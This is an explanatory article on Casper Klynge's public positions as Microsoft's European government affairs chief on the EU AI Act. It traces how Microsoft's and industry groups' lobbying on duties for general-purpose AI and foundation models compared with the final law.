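# Casper Klynge's public positions for Microsoft on the EU AI Act

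## Klynge's job at Microsoft and the making of the AI Act

Casper Klynge is a Danish diplomat who ran Microsoft's government affairs work in Europe from March 2020 until the autumn of 2022. Before that he was Denmark's ambassador to the technology industry, the first any country had appointed. While he was at Microsoft, the European Union was drafting the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. The dates of his statements matter because the Act changed a good deal between its first and last drafts, and he held the Microsoft job for only part of that time.

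Klynge spent most of his career in foreign affairs. In *New crew, (almost) same mission*, a post for Microsoft's EU policy blog, he recalled working in the Balkans, Sudan, Afghanistan and Indonesia for the Danish government, NATO and the EU. The Org, a site that hosts professional profiles, lists him as ambassador to Cyprus from 2013 and to Indonesia and some of its neighbours from 2014.

Klynge became Denmark's first technology ambassador in 2017. The foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, had argued that companies like Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries", and wanted an envoy to deal with them accordingly. According to The Local's *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role* (2017), the ambassador would be based in Silicon Valley with a global mandate to learn where the industry was heading and promote Danish interests there.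 Wenande (2020) reported in *Denmark to get new tech ambassador* that Klynge had indicated to the newspaper Politiken that he had struggled to get into meaningful discussions with the companies. He left at the end of February 2020 to join Microsoft, one of the companies Samuelsen had named. Denmark announced his successor that August.

### What the Microsoft post covered

Microsoft (2020) announced the appointment on 17 January, about six weeks before Klynge gave up the ambassadorship. He replaced John Frank, vice president of EU government affairs, who moved to New York to open an office for the company's dealings with the United Nations. As vice president of European government affairs, Klynge took charge of all the company's government affairs and public policy work across the continent, with staff in Brussels and elsewhere in Europe. "Government affairs" is the corporate term for a company's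 dealings with ministries, regulators and legislators, including lobbying. *Casper Klynge*, the OECD's speaker biography, also lists NATO and commercial partners among those his team dealt with.

He reported directly to Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and sat on the senior leadership team of the Corporate, External and Legal Affairs group alongside Fred Humphries, who ran government affairs in the United States. In that position he spoke for the company when he discussed European law in public, but he did not necessarily write its AI policy, and AI was one of many subjects he handled. Microsoft's author page *Casper Klynge* lists nine posts that he signed or co-signed between September 2020 and 10 December 2021. Their subjects include the Digital Markets Act (the EU's law on dominant platforms), cybercrime, climate policy and online safety, and none of their titles mentions the AI Act.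 One of his co-signers, Cornelia Kutterer, was senior director for "Rule of Law, Responsible Tech and Competition", a title closer to AI policy than his own.

Two weeks after Klynge started, the pandemic closed the Brussels office, and he spent his first months meeting European commissioners, members of the European Parliament and trade associations by video call. He described the new job as mostly a continuation of his earlier work: "now I'm helping Microsoft understand and support European priorities."

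Klynge also had a seat in Brussels on the executive board of DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry. Its general assembly elected the twenty-member board on 17 June 2021. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) listed Klynge as the member for Microsoft, alongside representatives of Google, SAP, Siemens, Cisco and ten national associations. He therefore helped govern the association that published its papers from those years, but one seat in twenty is weak evidence that he wrote or even approved any given sentence in them.

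### When he left

Klynge handed over the Microsoft post in September 2022. The best evidence is the biography of his successor, Nanna-Louise Wildfang Linde, a Danish competition lawyer who had been at Microsoft since 2005. Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Nanna-Louise Linde* lists her as responsible for European government affairs "since September 2022". This fits an interview that Microsoft published on 26 October that year. In *Protecting fundamental values and driving technological progress in the EU*, Linde (2022) appears as the newly appointed vice president and recalls first weeks that took her to the UN General Assembly in New York and a democracy forum in Athens.

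Klynge next worked for Dansk Erhverv, the Danish Chamber of Commerce. AALEP, an association of Brussels lobbyists, reports in *Tracking New Influencers in the News in September 2022* (2022) that he returned to Denmark to become the Chamber's deputy director. Danish government minutes from February 2024, published by the advisory council Digitaliseringsrådet (2024), still give him that title. His responsibilities at the Chamber included technology and digitalisation, so he still worked in a field that the AI Act affected.

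The Org gives slightly different dates, with the Chamber job starting in November 2022 and overlapping with the Microsoft job, which ends in December 2022. Klynge may have stayed on Microsoft's payroll for a while after handing over, or the profile may be imprecise. Either way, Linde was doing the Microsoft job by then. It is also unclear when Klynge's DIGITALEUROPE seat ended. The Org gives December 2022, while the biography that Zscaler (2024) published extends it into 2023. Linde held Microsoft's seat by June 2023 (DIGITALEUROPE, 2023). In August 2024 Klynge joined Zscaler, a cloud security company, as its head of government partnerships for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

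### The Commission's draft

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set out its thinking on AI in a White Paper in February 2020 and published a draft regulation on 21 April 2021. The draft followed what the Commission called a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses of AI. For example, it might impose no duties on image recognition in a photo album but heavy duties on the same technique at a border crossing.

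The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) names four levels of risk, which are unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Commission wanted to ban uses that posed an unacceptable risk. Its press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), gives as examples "social scoring" by governments, or rating people on their conduct, and talking toys that encourage children to do something dangerous. The high-risk level covered software that sorts CVs for recruiters, scores exams, decides who gets a loan or weighs the reliability of evidence for the police. It also covered AI that serves as a safety component of a product, as in robot-assisted surgery. The legal journal eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* gives chatbots as an example of limited risk and spam filters as an example of minimal risk.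 Under the draft, a chatbot's maker had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine, and spam filters carried no obligations.

Most of the text dealt with high-risk systems. Articles 9 to 15 contained the technical requirements, and anyone selling such a system had to:

- run a risk management process for as long as the system was in use;
- train and test it on data that was relevant, representative and checked for bias;
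- write technical documentation from which an authority could judge compliance;
- build in automatic logging, so that investigators could later trace what the system had done;
- give the organisations using it clear instructions, including its known limits;
- design it so that a person could oversee it and step in;
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Before the system went on sale, the company also had to put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against those requirements. In most of the sensitive areas on the Commission's list, the company could do this itself. It then had to put the CE mark on the system, as makers of toys and machines do, and enter the system in a public EU database.

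Nearly all of these duties fell on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The organisation that uses the system in its own work had fewer duties. The 2021 draft called this organisation the "user", but the final Act uses the clearer term "deployer", which does not include a person chatting with a bot at home. Suppose a software firm sells a CV-sorting program to a supermarket chain. The firm is the provider and must meet the whole list above. The chain is the deployer and must follow the instructions, monitor the program, keep the logs and report serious incidents. Being based outside Europe did not exempt either of them. Reed Smith's *The proposed European regulation on artificial intelligence* (2021), a law firm summary, explains that the draft covered any provider selling into the EU, wherever it had its offices.

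The split works well when one company builds a product for one job, but less well for a company like Microsoft, which also sells AI tools that customers turn into their own products. The draft sorted systems by their "intended purpose", the use the provider had specified. General-purpose AI can serve many uses, so its maker need not specify any of the sensitive ones. If a customer adapts such a tool to sort CVs, somebody has to meet the high-risk requirements, and the draft had no rules written for that case. Microsoft's lobbying on general-purpose AI came to focus mainly on who should meet those requirements.

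### His tenure set against the law

For an EU law of this kind, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position on the Commission's proposal. The three institutions then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues.

The Council started first, and its working party discussed the proposal at eight meetings between July and mid-November 2021. Eighteen governments sent written comments. On 29 November Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a partial redraft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It extended the ban on social scoring to private companies and added insurance to the high-risk areas. A new Article 52a treated general-purpose AI as having no intended purpose, so selling or using it would not in itself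 trigger any of the Act's requirements. The new definition of AI mentioned "generative AI systems" that produce text, video or images, a year before they were widely used. The presidency ran out of time to redraft the high-risk requirements.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. They describe the Parliament's June 2023 text as the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI. The Parliament used that text to define a new category, the foundation model, as a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that challenged the Parliament's approach in the trilogues that autumn, and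 the negotiators needed a final session of some 36 hours to reach a deal. The final Act drops the term "foundation model" and refers only to general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them.

| Date | The law | Klynge at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2020 | Commission publishes its White Paper on AI | Danish tech ambassador, due to join Microsoft on 1 March |
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | Microsoft |
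| 29 November 2021 | First Council text on general-purpose AI | Microsoft |
| September 2022 | Council still working on its position | Hands over to Linde |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Danish Chamber of Commerce |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position | Danish Chamber of Commerce |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | Danish Chamber of Commerce |
| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement in trilogue | Danish Chamber of Commerce |
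| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Joins Zscaler the same month |

Klynge therefore ran Microsoft's European government affairs when the Commission proposed the Act and when the Council first tried to address general-purpose AI, and he stayed for roughly ten months after that attempt. Microsoft made its requests in that period while he held that role. ChatGPT came out about two months after Linde took over. Even by The Org's later date for Klynge's departure, he left before the Parliament's 2023 work on foundation models and the trilogues. A Microsoft paper from 2023 is evidence of the company's position under Linde, and Klynge made any comments on the Act that year as an officer of the Danish Chamber of Commerce.

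## What Klynge said himself about regulating AI

Klynge gave his most detailed account of how the EU should regulate AI in June 2020, three and a half months into his job at Microsoft and ten months before there was a draft law. His later statements were more general. For some of them, Microsoft published mostly a staff summary of what he said, which is weaker evidence of his views than a blog post he signed, even though several people may have worked on the post.

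### The five requests of June 2020

On 15 June 2020 Microsoft published its response to the Commission's White Paper, and Klynge signed a blog post, *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe*, highlighting its main points. The Commission had proposed to treat an AI application as high-risk if both its sector and its use carried significant risks. A few uses, such as recruitment, would count as high-risk in every sector. High-risk applications would face much the same requirements as in the later draft, including a check before sale. Klynge commended the Commission for this approach and made five suggestions, which he put in his own words but presented as Microsoft's requests.

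He first asked the EU to encourage companies to adopt governance standards, meaning internal procedures for building and using AI responsibly. For example, he said developers should be open about the limitations and risks of their systems. If they did not do this voluntarily, the law should require it, "at least for high-risk use cases". The Commission wanted a legal duty for high-risk applications from the start, so his request might have delayed a duty that he accepted in principle.

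His second request was to leave room for positive uses, so that the cost of compliance does not keep a product off the market when AI would make it safer or better. For example, if that cost led a manufacturer to drop a hospital scanner that uses AI to find tumours doctors miss, a safety rule would leave patients worse off. Legislators could weigh benefits when they decide what counts as high-risk, or lighten the checks for products that replace something more dangerous. Klynge did not choose between these options. He also did not say who would judge whether a product was safer, which is a problem because a check before sale is one of the main ways to find out.

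Klynge's third request would have changed the structure of the law most. He wanted different rules and compliance checks for risks to safety and risks to fundamental rights. A factory robot that might hit a worker is a safety risk, and engineers can test for it before the robot goes on sale. A CV filter that rejects too many women is a risk to fundamental rights. That harm depends partly on how the employer uses the filter, and it may only show up across hundreds of applicants. Separate rules could keep product testing for the robot and rely more on audits of the filter in use.

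The Commission did not take this up. Its 2021 draft applied the same technical requirements to both kinds of risk, although the procedure for checking them could differ. Microsoft seems to have stopped pressing the point by then. In an unsigned post that September, *A Balancing Act* (2021), the company applauded the ambition to set "a single, uniform set of requirements" and called the goal achievable, but complained that many of the requirements were too prescriptive.

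Klynge's fourth request was for the law to clarify which requirements applied to developers, deployers and other end-users, and to give each responsibility to "those best placed to comply". For the CV filter, the developer might have to test for bias and the employer might have to review the rejections. This request was hardly controversial in June 2020, because the Commission had written much the same in the White Paper. The Commission expected developers to be best placed to deal with risks from development, and deployers to be better placed to deal with some risks that arise in use.

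Finally, he asked the EU to rely on existing law as much as possible and adopt new laws where needed. EU rules on product safety, data protection and discrimination at work already applied to AI. Legislators who followed this advice would fill gaps in those rules and might not write a general AI law. The Commission had started from the same laws but concluded that AI might need its own legislation, partly because opaque systems make breaches hard to prove. Klynge did not name a gap or an existing law that was sufficient, so it is unclear how much new law he thought was necessary.

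### "Tech fit for Europe"

For the next nine months, Klynge wrote mostly about Europe's right to set rules for technology in general. In a post on 24 June 2020, he again praised the EU for working towards an AI law. He cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, as proof that European rules could become a global standard. He also took up an argument by Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, that digital sovereignty means Europe having the final say over the rules for all technology companies, including foreign ones. He called the concerns behind it legitimate.

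In August he wrote an opinion piece for Euronews with Ralph Haupter, Microsoft's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Haupter and Klynge (2020) wanted Europe to keep the lead in "defining the guardrails for technology and holding companies accountable". A month later this became a slogan, "Tech Fit 4 Europe", a play on the Commission's own "Europe Fit for the Digital Age". In *It's time to make tech fit for Europe*, Klynge (2020) promised help with digital skills, climate targets and internet access. He favoured "a rules-based approach" and wrote that American companies had to respect Europe's wish to control its own data, but he made no proposal about AI rules.

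Klynge was a little blunter when he spoke at a webinar of the Institute of International and European Affairs, an Irish think tank, on 29 March 2021, about three weeks before the Commission published its draft. Devane (2021), reporting for the news agency PA, quoted him as saying that Europe was rolling out a "fairly impressive or frightening regulatory agenda depending on where you're sitting". Klynge called this "only natural" after the pandemic and Brexit, and given Europe's dependence on foreign technology. He was talking about digital regulation as a whole, and he did not say which of the two adjectives reflected Microsoft's view.

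### After the Commission published its draft

That April, a few days after the Commission presented its proposal, Vestager spoke with Klynge at Microsoft's annual Data Science & Law Forum, which was held online and focused on how to put responsible AI into practice. Microsoft's published account quotes only Vestager and includes none of Klynge's views. She said the rules should create legal certainty "both for those who develop and for those who use AI", which is close to Klynge's fourth request.

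His next recorded appearance was in June 2021 at the AI Summit held by the news outlet POLITICO, where the technology editor Nicholas Vinocur interviewed him. Microsoft's *Casper Klynge shares his thoughts on tech regulation in Europe* is an unsigned summary with one direct quotation. In it, Klynge says that most of the regulation on its way is "very much aligned with what we think is incredibly important", which he describes as responsible technology that meets high standards on human rights and privacy. The quotation does not mention AI, and his remark could also cover the new laws for online platforms that the EU was working on at the time.

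In the two lines of the summary that concern the AI Act, Microsoft paraphrases Klynge as saying that regulating high-risk uses is the right approach and that lawmakers should take care not to stifle innovation in Europe. He probably said something like this, since both points match his 2020 post. But the wording is the summary writer's, so it should not be quoted as Klynge's.

On 15 June he and Fred Humphries, his counterpart in Washington, signed *Stronger Together*, a post about relations between the EU and the United States. It called for "coordination—if not full convergence" in governing technology. They were encouraged by the American government's response to the Commission's AI proposal and saw a possible foundation for cooperation between regulators. They also wanted industry and civil society to have a formal way to advise the new EU-US Trade and Technology Council. Similar rules,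 whether strict or lenient, would be cheaper to follow for a company that sells the same products in both markets.

Cornelia Kutterer, the Microsoft policy director who later co-signed a post with Klynge, spoke for the company on the details of the draft. Microsoft's account of a June 2021 panel, *Will the EU’s planned AI regulation safeguard fundamental rights and encourage innovation?*, lists her as a speaker alongside a Commission director and a member of the European Parliament. She also spoke at an event of the American Chamber of Commerce in Norway. According to AmCham, she agreed that the Act should set out what companies had to achieve, but wanted it to be "less prescriptive on how they achieve" it. Legislators could act on that criticism. Klynge's signed posts from 2021 contain nothing comparable about the AI Act.

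In October he and Haupter returned to the general theme in *As data-led businesses boom, is Europe ready?*, a post on Microsoft's policy blog. They rejected "unfettered, un-regulated innovation at all costs" and proposed European "terms and conditions" for the data economy, without saying what these should be. They said companies should follow both the letter and the spirit of the terms.

Klynge endorsed the Act most clearly on 3 November 2021, in his signed foreword to *Data Science & Law Forum 3.0 Summary Report*, which covered the April forum (Klynge, 2021). He welcomed the proposed AI Act by name and shared its goal of AI that is safe and respects fundamental rights. He wrote that the technology industry had to adapt to European rules and values, "not the other way around". He also repeated a line from June 2020, "The hard question is how to do it." In 2020 he had followed it with five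 suggestions, but this time he offered the forum's report as a contribution to the answer and made no requests of his own, although Microsoft had already sent the Commission its comments on the draft.

There is much less from 2022. The programme for Microsoft's *Europe's Digital Transformation* conference in Brussels on 28 June 2022 lists Klynge for five minutes of introductory remarks. The sessions were about economic recovery, data sharing, sustainability and public services.

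Klynge returned to AI regulation after moving to the Danish Chamber of Commerce, in a talk called *Europe's (AI) Dilemma* for the Danish engineers' association IDA. According to the abstract, he discussed the worry that AI would make Europe even more dependent on foreign technology. The abstract describes regulation as what seemed to be the "(only) answer" and follows this with the question, "But does it strike the right balance?" This is more sceptical than the 2021 foreword, but he no longer spoke for Microsoft, and the abstract may not be in his own words.

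### How much he committed himself to

Klynge could have made most of his 2021 statements about a much stricter or a much weaker law. Technology companies could "adapt to European rules" under a law that banned facial recognition or one that asked only for a voluntary code. His statements about guardrails, European values and the balance between innovation and protection would also fit either law. In his signed posts he did not name an article of the draft he wanted to change, a use of AI he wanted to ban, or an item he would take off the high-risk list.

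Three of the 2020 requests are more informative because they can be compared with the 2021 draft. The draft met the condition in the first request by requiring providers of high-risk systems to disclose known limits. It largely did not adopt the third, on separate rules for safety and rights. It went against the fourth by putting nearly all the duties on the provider. The requests about positive uses and existing law suggest lighter regulation, but Klynge did not indicate how light.

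Klynge's other statements had some substance. He accepted binding rules for high-risk AI before the Commission had drafted any, and later welcomed the Act by name. That would have made it awkward for Microsoft to oppose the law outright, but the company still sought large changes to it.

### The fourth request and general-purpose AI

The largest of those changes came from the request about who should carry which duties. In the September 2021 post, Microsoft gave the example of a restaurant that buys a text analytics service. The restaurant might use it to scan customer reviews for praise, which is low-risk, or to search job applicants' CVs for key words, which could affect their fundamental rights. The supplier often cannot see how its customer uses the service. Microsoft therefore asked the EU to add a "deployer" role to the Act and to place accountability with those closest to the people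 affected. It accepted that suppliers should still test their systems, be transparent about them and have governance procedures.

The argument applies more strongly to general-purpose AI, which has no single intended use. Morrison (2022), in *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'*, reported that by September 2022 industry groups wanted the Act to exclude general-purpose AI altogether, and that the software trade association BSA linked this to the allocation of responsibilities.

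Klynge's 2020 wording does not go that far, and someone could use it to argue the opposite. The customer knows what the system is for, but the developer knows what data went into it and can test or retrain it. If the law gives each duty to whoever is best placed to meet it, duties about training data and testing should fall on the developer, even when the developer has no particular use in mind. Klynge did not address what should happen when one company controls how a system is used and another has the information needed to make it safe, as is usual with general-purpose AI.

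Klynge has made no known public statement on general-purpose AI or foundation models. His last signed post on Microsoft's EU policy blog was about the Digital Markets Act. It appeared in December 2021, eleven days after the Council's first text on general-purpose AI. He may have discussed the subject on a panel or in the Danish press in 2022, and he could have raised it privately with officials at any time, so the lack of a known statement is only weak evidence that he had no position.

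## What Microsoft asked for on general-purpose AI and foundation models

While Klynge ran Microsoft's European government affairs, the company and its trade associations argued that the Act's duties should fall mainly on companies that use AI for sensitive purposes, and much less on those that supply general-purpose AI. In 2023, under Linde, Microsoft accepted some duties for suppliers but wanted to limit them to the most capable models.

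Suppose the software firm builds its CV-sorting program on a language model licensed from a larger company, which trained the model on a huge body of text. The program ranks applicants, and the supermarket chain uses the rankings to hire. If the program ranks women below equally qualified men, the cause could be the training data, the firm's instructions to the model or the way the chain uses the rankings.

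Under the 2021 draft, the software firm had the provider's duties and the chain had the user's, while the model developer had no specific duties. Recital 60, part of the draft's explanatory preamble, only encouraged suppliers to cooperate with the companies they supplied. Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, read the draft the same way and warned in a policy brief that a firm adapting a general-purpose model, or training it further on its own data, would take on all of a provider's responsibilities.

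### Requests made during Klynge's tenure

The software trade association BSA worried that the draft might still apply to model developers. Microsoft helped found BSA in 1988 and was one of its 31 listed members in 2021. In a paper of 6 August that year, BSA complained that a developer of general-purpose AI seemed to have to either meet all the Act's requirements or forbid its customers by contract to use the AI in any area the Act covered. BSA also feared that a customer's actions could retroactively make a developer subject to the high-risk rules.

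BSA therefore asked legislators to state that the developer of a general-purpose AI is not its provider. The "deployer" would become the provider once it put the AI to a high-risk use. BSA used "deployer" more broadly than the final Act does, including companies that combine models into larger systems. In the CV case, the software firm would be a deployer in this sense and would have the provider's duties.

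In the same paper, BSA wrote that the most responsibility should lie with whoever decides the purpose and method of training or using a model. This principle partly supports the opposite position, since it implies that the model developer, who decides how to train the model, should be responsible for at least the training, though BSA did not draw that conclusion.

Six weeks later, in the post with the restaurant example, Microsoft made similar requests in its own name. It wanted to move the reference to technology suppliers from Recital 60 into the binding text, and to make those closest to a system's use responsible for monitoring it after its sale. The post does not mention general-purpose AI, but the restaurant's text analytics service raises the same problem, and BSA had also used text analytics as an example of a model that customers build into something larger.

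Both documents date from Klynge's tenure, but neither names him. The Microsoft post is better evidence of what the company wanted, because BSA also had to satisfy members such as IBM, Oracle and Salesforce.

### The joint statement and the "no need" letter

Under the Council's first text, general-purpose AI would not in itself trigger any requirements. France, which took over the presidency in January 2022, instead proposed that providers of general-purpose AI meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers might use their systems for high-risk purposes. Providers would check their own compliance. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites Council minutes from May 2022 in which governments disagreed about whether the Act should cover general-purpose AI at all.

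On 27 September 2022, ten industry associations, including BSA, published a joint statement urging the EU to reject these proposals (BSA, 2022). They argued that the rules would place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and harm open-source development. For example, if most customers used a language model to draft emails but a few used it to screen CVs, its developer would face high-risk duties.

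Sebastiano Toffaletti, who headed the European Digital SME Alliance, told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies had asked some firms in the Alliance's network to sign. The Alliance advised them not to because it saw no benefit for small firms. Schyns points out that exempting the model developer would leave the compliance work to companies like the software firm.

The statement appeared in the month Klynge handed over to Linde, though the day of the handover is unknown. Its signatories were all associations, so Klynge did not sign it for Microsoft.

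A blunter document followed in November. Schyns describes it as Microsoft's own open letter to the Czech presidency of the Council and quotes the company as seeing "no need" for a separate section on general-purpose AI. Perrigo's TIME article *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (2023) describes the same text as an industry group's letter that Microsoft co-signed.

The letter shows TIME is right about who wrote it. The Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic's *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022) is dated 7 November and addressed to three Czech ministers. The Confederation's AI platform wrote it for itself and "the undersigned companies", and the quoted words come from the platform's comments at the end. Two days later, the Confederation announced the letter as its platform's initiative in *An open letter to discuss the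 Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). Microsoft supported the letter by signing it, but its signature doesn't mean it chose the wording.

There is no evidence that Klynge signed. The letter names no individual signatory, and by then Linde had held the Microsoft post for more than a month.

The Confederation wanted to keep the Commission's original approach, in which whoever gave a system its intended purpose would be the provider, and general-purpose suppliers would help their customers out of commercial interest. It also suggested giving companies that use AI for high-risk purposes a right to demand a written agreement from the developer, but only if the developer had "agreed to provide the AI system for a high-risk use case". A model developer could avoid having to sign one by selling the model without agreeing to its use for CV screening.

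On 6 December the Council kept the principle that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose AI, but it left the Commission to decide later how to adapt them. Schyns called this postponement "a win for Big Tech". But the Confederation had argued against it, saying that leaving the decision to the Commission would prolong legal uncertainty.

### Who knows the use, and who can correct the model

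The Confederation mainly argued that a developer cannot meet the high-risk requirements without knowing what its product is for. One general-purpose product could have hundreds or thousands of applications. An error rate that is harmless when a restaurant chain sorts reviews may be unacceptable when it sorts job applicants. The chain also decides whether a person reads the low-ranked CVs, and the model developer may never find out.

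Critics replied that only the developer can see and correct how the model was trained. In April 2023 researchers including Amba Kak and Timnit Gebru published a policy brief with 57 signatories, arguing that the Act should cover general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* summarises their objection to exempting the original developers. The software firm in the CV case can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and check whether the rankings change. It can then remove names or rewrite its instructions. But it usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model, and the bias may return through other clues, such as a women's football team listed under hobbies.

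In a written statement to the German Bundestag, Muller responded to the claim that developers cannot anticipate every use. Muller argued that the draft's data rules already addressed gaps and shortcomings in the data, so a developer could identify these without predicting each application. For example, the developer could warn that the model had been trained on few CVs in Danish.

Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, told Perrigo that even the people who create these models do not know everything the models can do, and that finding out for GPT-4 would probably take years.

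Both sides were right about the facts, but those facts support different duties for the developer and its customers. The software firm and the chain are better placed to judge whether the rankings are fair and to decide when a person should step in. The developer is better placed to document the training data, secure the model and test it for common biases, and it can do much of this without knowing its customers. The Confederation therefore went too far in claiming that a developer could not comply with "any of the requirements for high risk". It also conceded, by proposing written agreements, that customers might need the developer's help to comply. Contracts could secure that help, but a small software firm may have little bargaining power with a large supplier.

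Mozilla wanted to divide the duties between the two companies, which also fits Klynge's fourth request of 2020.

### What changed in 2023

In March 2023 Microsoft was still telling EU officials that rules should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to Commission minutes quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak recalled a meeting that month at which members of Microsoft's ethics team pushed for voluntary commitments.

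By June Microsoft had accepted rules for some models. On 29 June, two weeks after the Parliament adopted its position, the company's president, Brad Smith, set out proposals for Europe in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*. He wrote that obligations should apply to "a defined class of highly capable foundation models" and match the risks of the model itself. He also proposed licensing such models as part of a voluntary code for the G7 countries. Companies that build or use applications would remain responsible for their own decisions.

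Smith also wanted to adapt the "know your customer" practice, in which banks check who their clients are and monitor what they do. Microsoft's version involved knowing "one's cloud, one's customers, and one's content". This weakens the argument that suppliers cannot know how customers use their products. A model developer that ran such checks could at least learn that one of its customers sells hiring software.

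Microsoft's requests became more detailed during the trilogues. In a position paper from about September, it preferred the Parliament's text to the Council's, which it said would treat many low-risk general-purpose systems as high-risk. The Parliament's Article 28b required developers of foundation models to deal with foreseeable risks, and developers of generative models to summarise their use of copyrighted training data. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft asked the negotiators to:

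- remove the references to independent experts, who would have helped evaluate the models;
- exempt foundation models that companies had not placed on the market;
- drop the copyright summary, which it called "disproportionate and burdensome";
- limit transparency duties to "image, audio and video";
- replace reporting on environmental impact with a focus on "energy efficiency".

Corporate Europe Observatory reads the fourth request as covering the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. If so, the request would have exempted many text chatbots from that duty and contradicted Smith, who had written in June that Microsoft fully supported it. But Corporate Europe Observatory quotes only four words of the request, so Microsoft may have meant only the labelling of AI-generated content.

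In an updated paper of 13 October, Microsoft asked for rules "focusing only on the most capable category of models on the market and anticipated". The negotiators were then discussing a special tier for very capable models. Smith had already proposed a similar category in June, though the paper may still have been partly a quick tactical response, as Corporate Europe Observatory presents it.

Between November 2022 and October 2023, Microsoft went from supporting a letter against any section on general-purpose AI to accepting duties for a small group of models. The change seems to have come between March and June 2023. ChatGPT had made it much harder to argue that only applications mattered, and the Parliament was already working on rules for models, so a narrow category may have looked like the best result still available. Smith instead cited a year's work with the most advanced models. These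 explanations could both be true, and the public documents do not show which mattered more.

Microsoft still wanted companies like the software firm to carry the duties tied to a particular use, and still opposed most duties for ordinary models. Its trade associations did not necessarily change position with it. In a statement of 27 November (DOT Europe, *AI Act*, 2023), BSA and other associations criticised the proposals on foundation models for their unclear scope and definitions.

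### The requests and the final Act

Every version of the law gave the software firm the full high-risk duties and the chain a lighter set, but the model developer's duties changed much more from version to version.

| Text | What the model developer owes | What the software firm gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, April 2021 | No specific duties | Whatever help the contract provides |
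| Industry letter, November 2022 | No direct duties | Help by contract, if the developer agreed to a high-risk use |
| Council text, December 2022 | Some high-risk requirements, with details to follow | A model that meets them, once the Commission has set the details |
| Parliament text, June 2023 | Reduce foreseeable risks; summarise copyrighted training data | A model already checked for foreseeable risks |
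| Microsoft's request, October 2023 | Duties only if the model is among the most capable | No guaranteed help if the model is an ordinary one |
| Final Act, 2024 | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content; more for the most capable models | Documentation of what the model can and cannot do |

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes the result as a parallel regime for models that legislators added to a law designed around systems. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes four roles: the foundation model provider, the fine-tuner, the integrator and the deployer. The software firm is an integrator, and also a fine-tuner if it trains the model further on old CVs.

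The developer must give the firm enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet the firm's own duties under the Act. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that this includes the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can go into. The firm therefore no longer relies on the developer to volunteer basic information. But the Act does not generally require the developer of an ordinary model to correct a bias that the firm finds.

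The October 2023 request was partly successful. The Act presumes that a model belongs in its top category, "systemic risk", if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Developers of less capable models still have the basic duties, with exemptions for open-source models.

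Microsoft got much of what it wanted on unreleased models and outside experts. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Developers must test the most capable models but do not have to hire independent evaluators, although the Commission can appoint its own. Developers must also document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, which is a narrower measure than its environmental impact.

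The company did not get what it wanted on copyright or text. Developers must publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Chatbots must generally make clear that they are AI, and the duty to mark AI-generated content covers text as well as images, audio and video.

### The rules in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In November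 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The start date for the software firm's duties is less clear. The Act originally set August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that could last until December 2027. Mätzler mentions rules on models, transparency and banned practices taking effect or becoming enforceable in August, but not the high-risk duties, which suggests that the delay went through. If so, the model developer currently faces enforceable rules while the software firm does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, which is roughly the reverse of what the industry letter asked for in 2022.

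In January 2025 Microsoft was still asking the EU to clarify how far developers must go to stop customers from breaking the rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Asking EU for Clarity on AI Developer Responsibility* (2025). Later that year it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

BSA remains more critical. In May 2025, it objected to draft guidelines that relied partly on the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models the rules cover (BSA, 2025). That July, it told the Commission that a system's intended purpose must remain the key factor in deciding whether it is high-risk, and warned against treating all multi-use AI as high-risk.

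## What lobbying records show about Microsoft's access and influence

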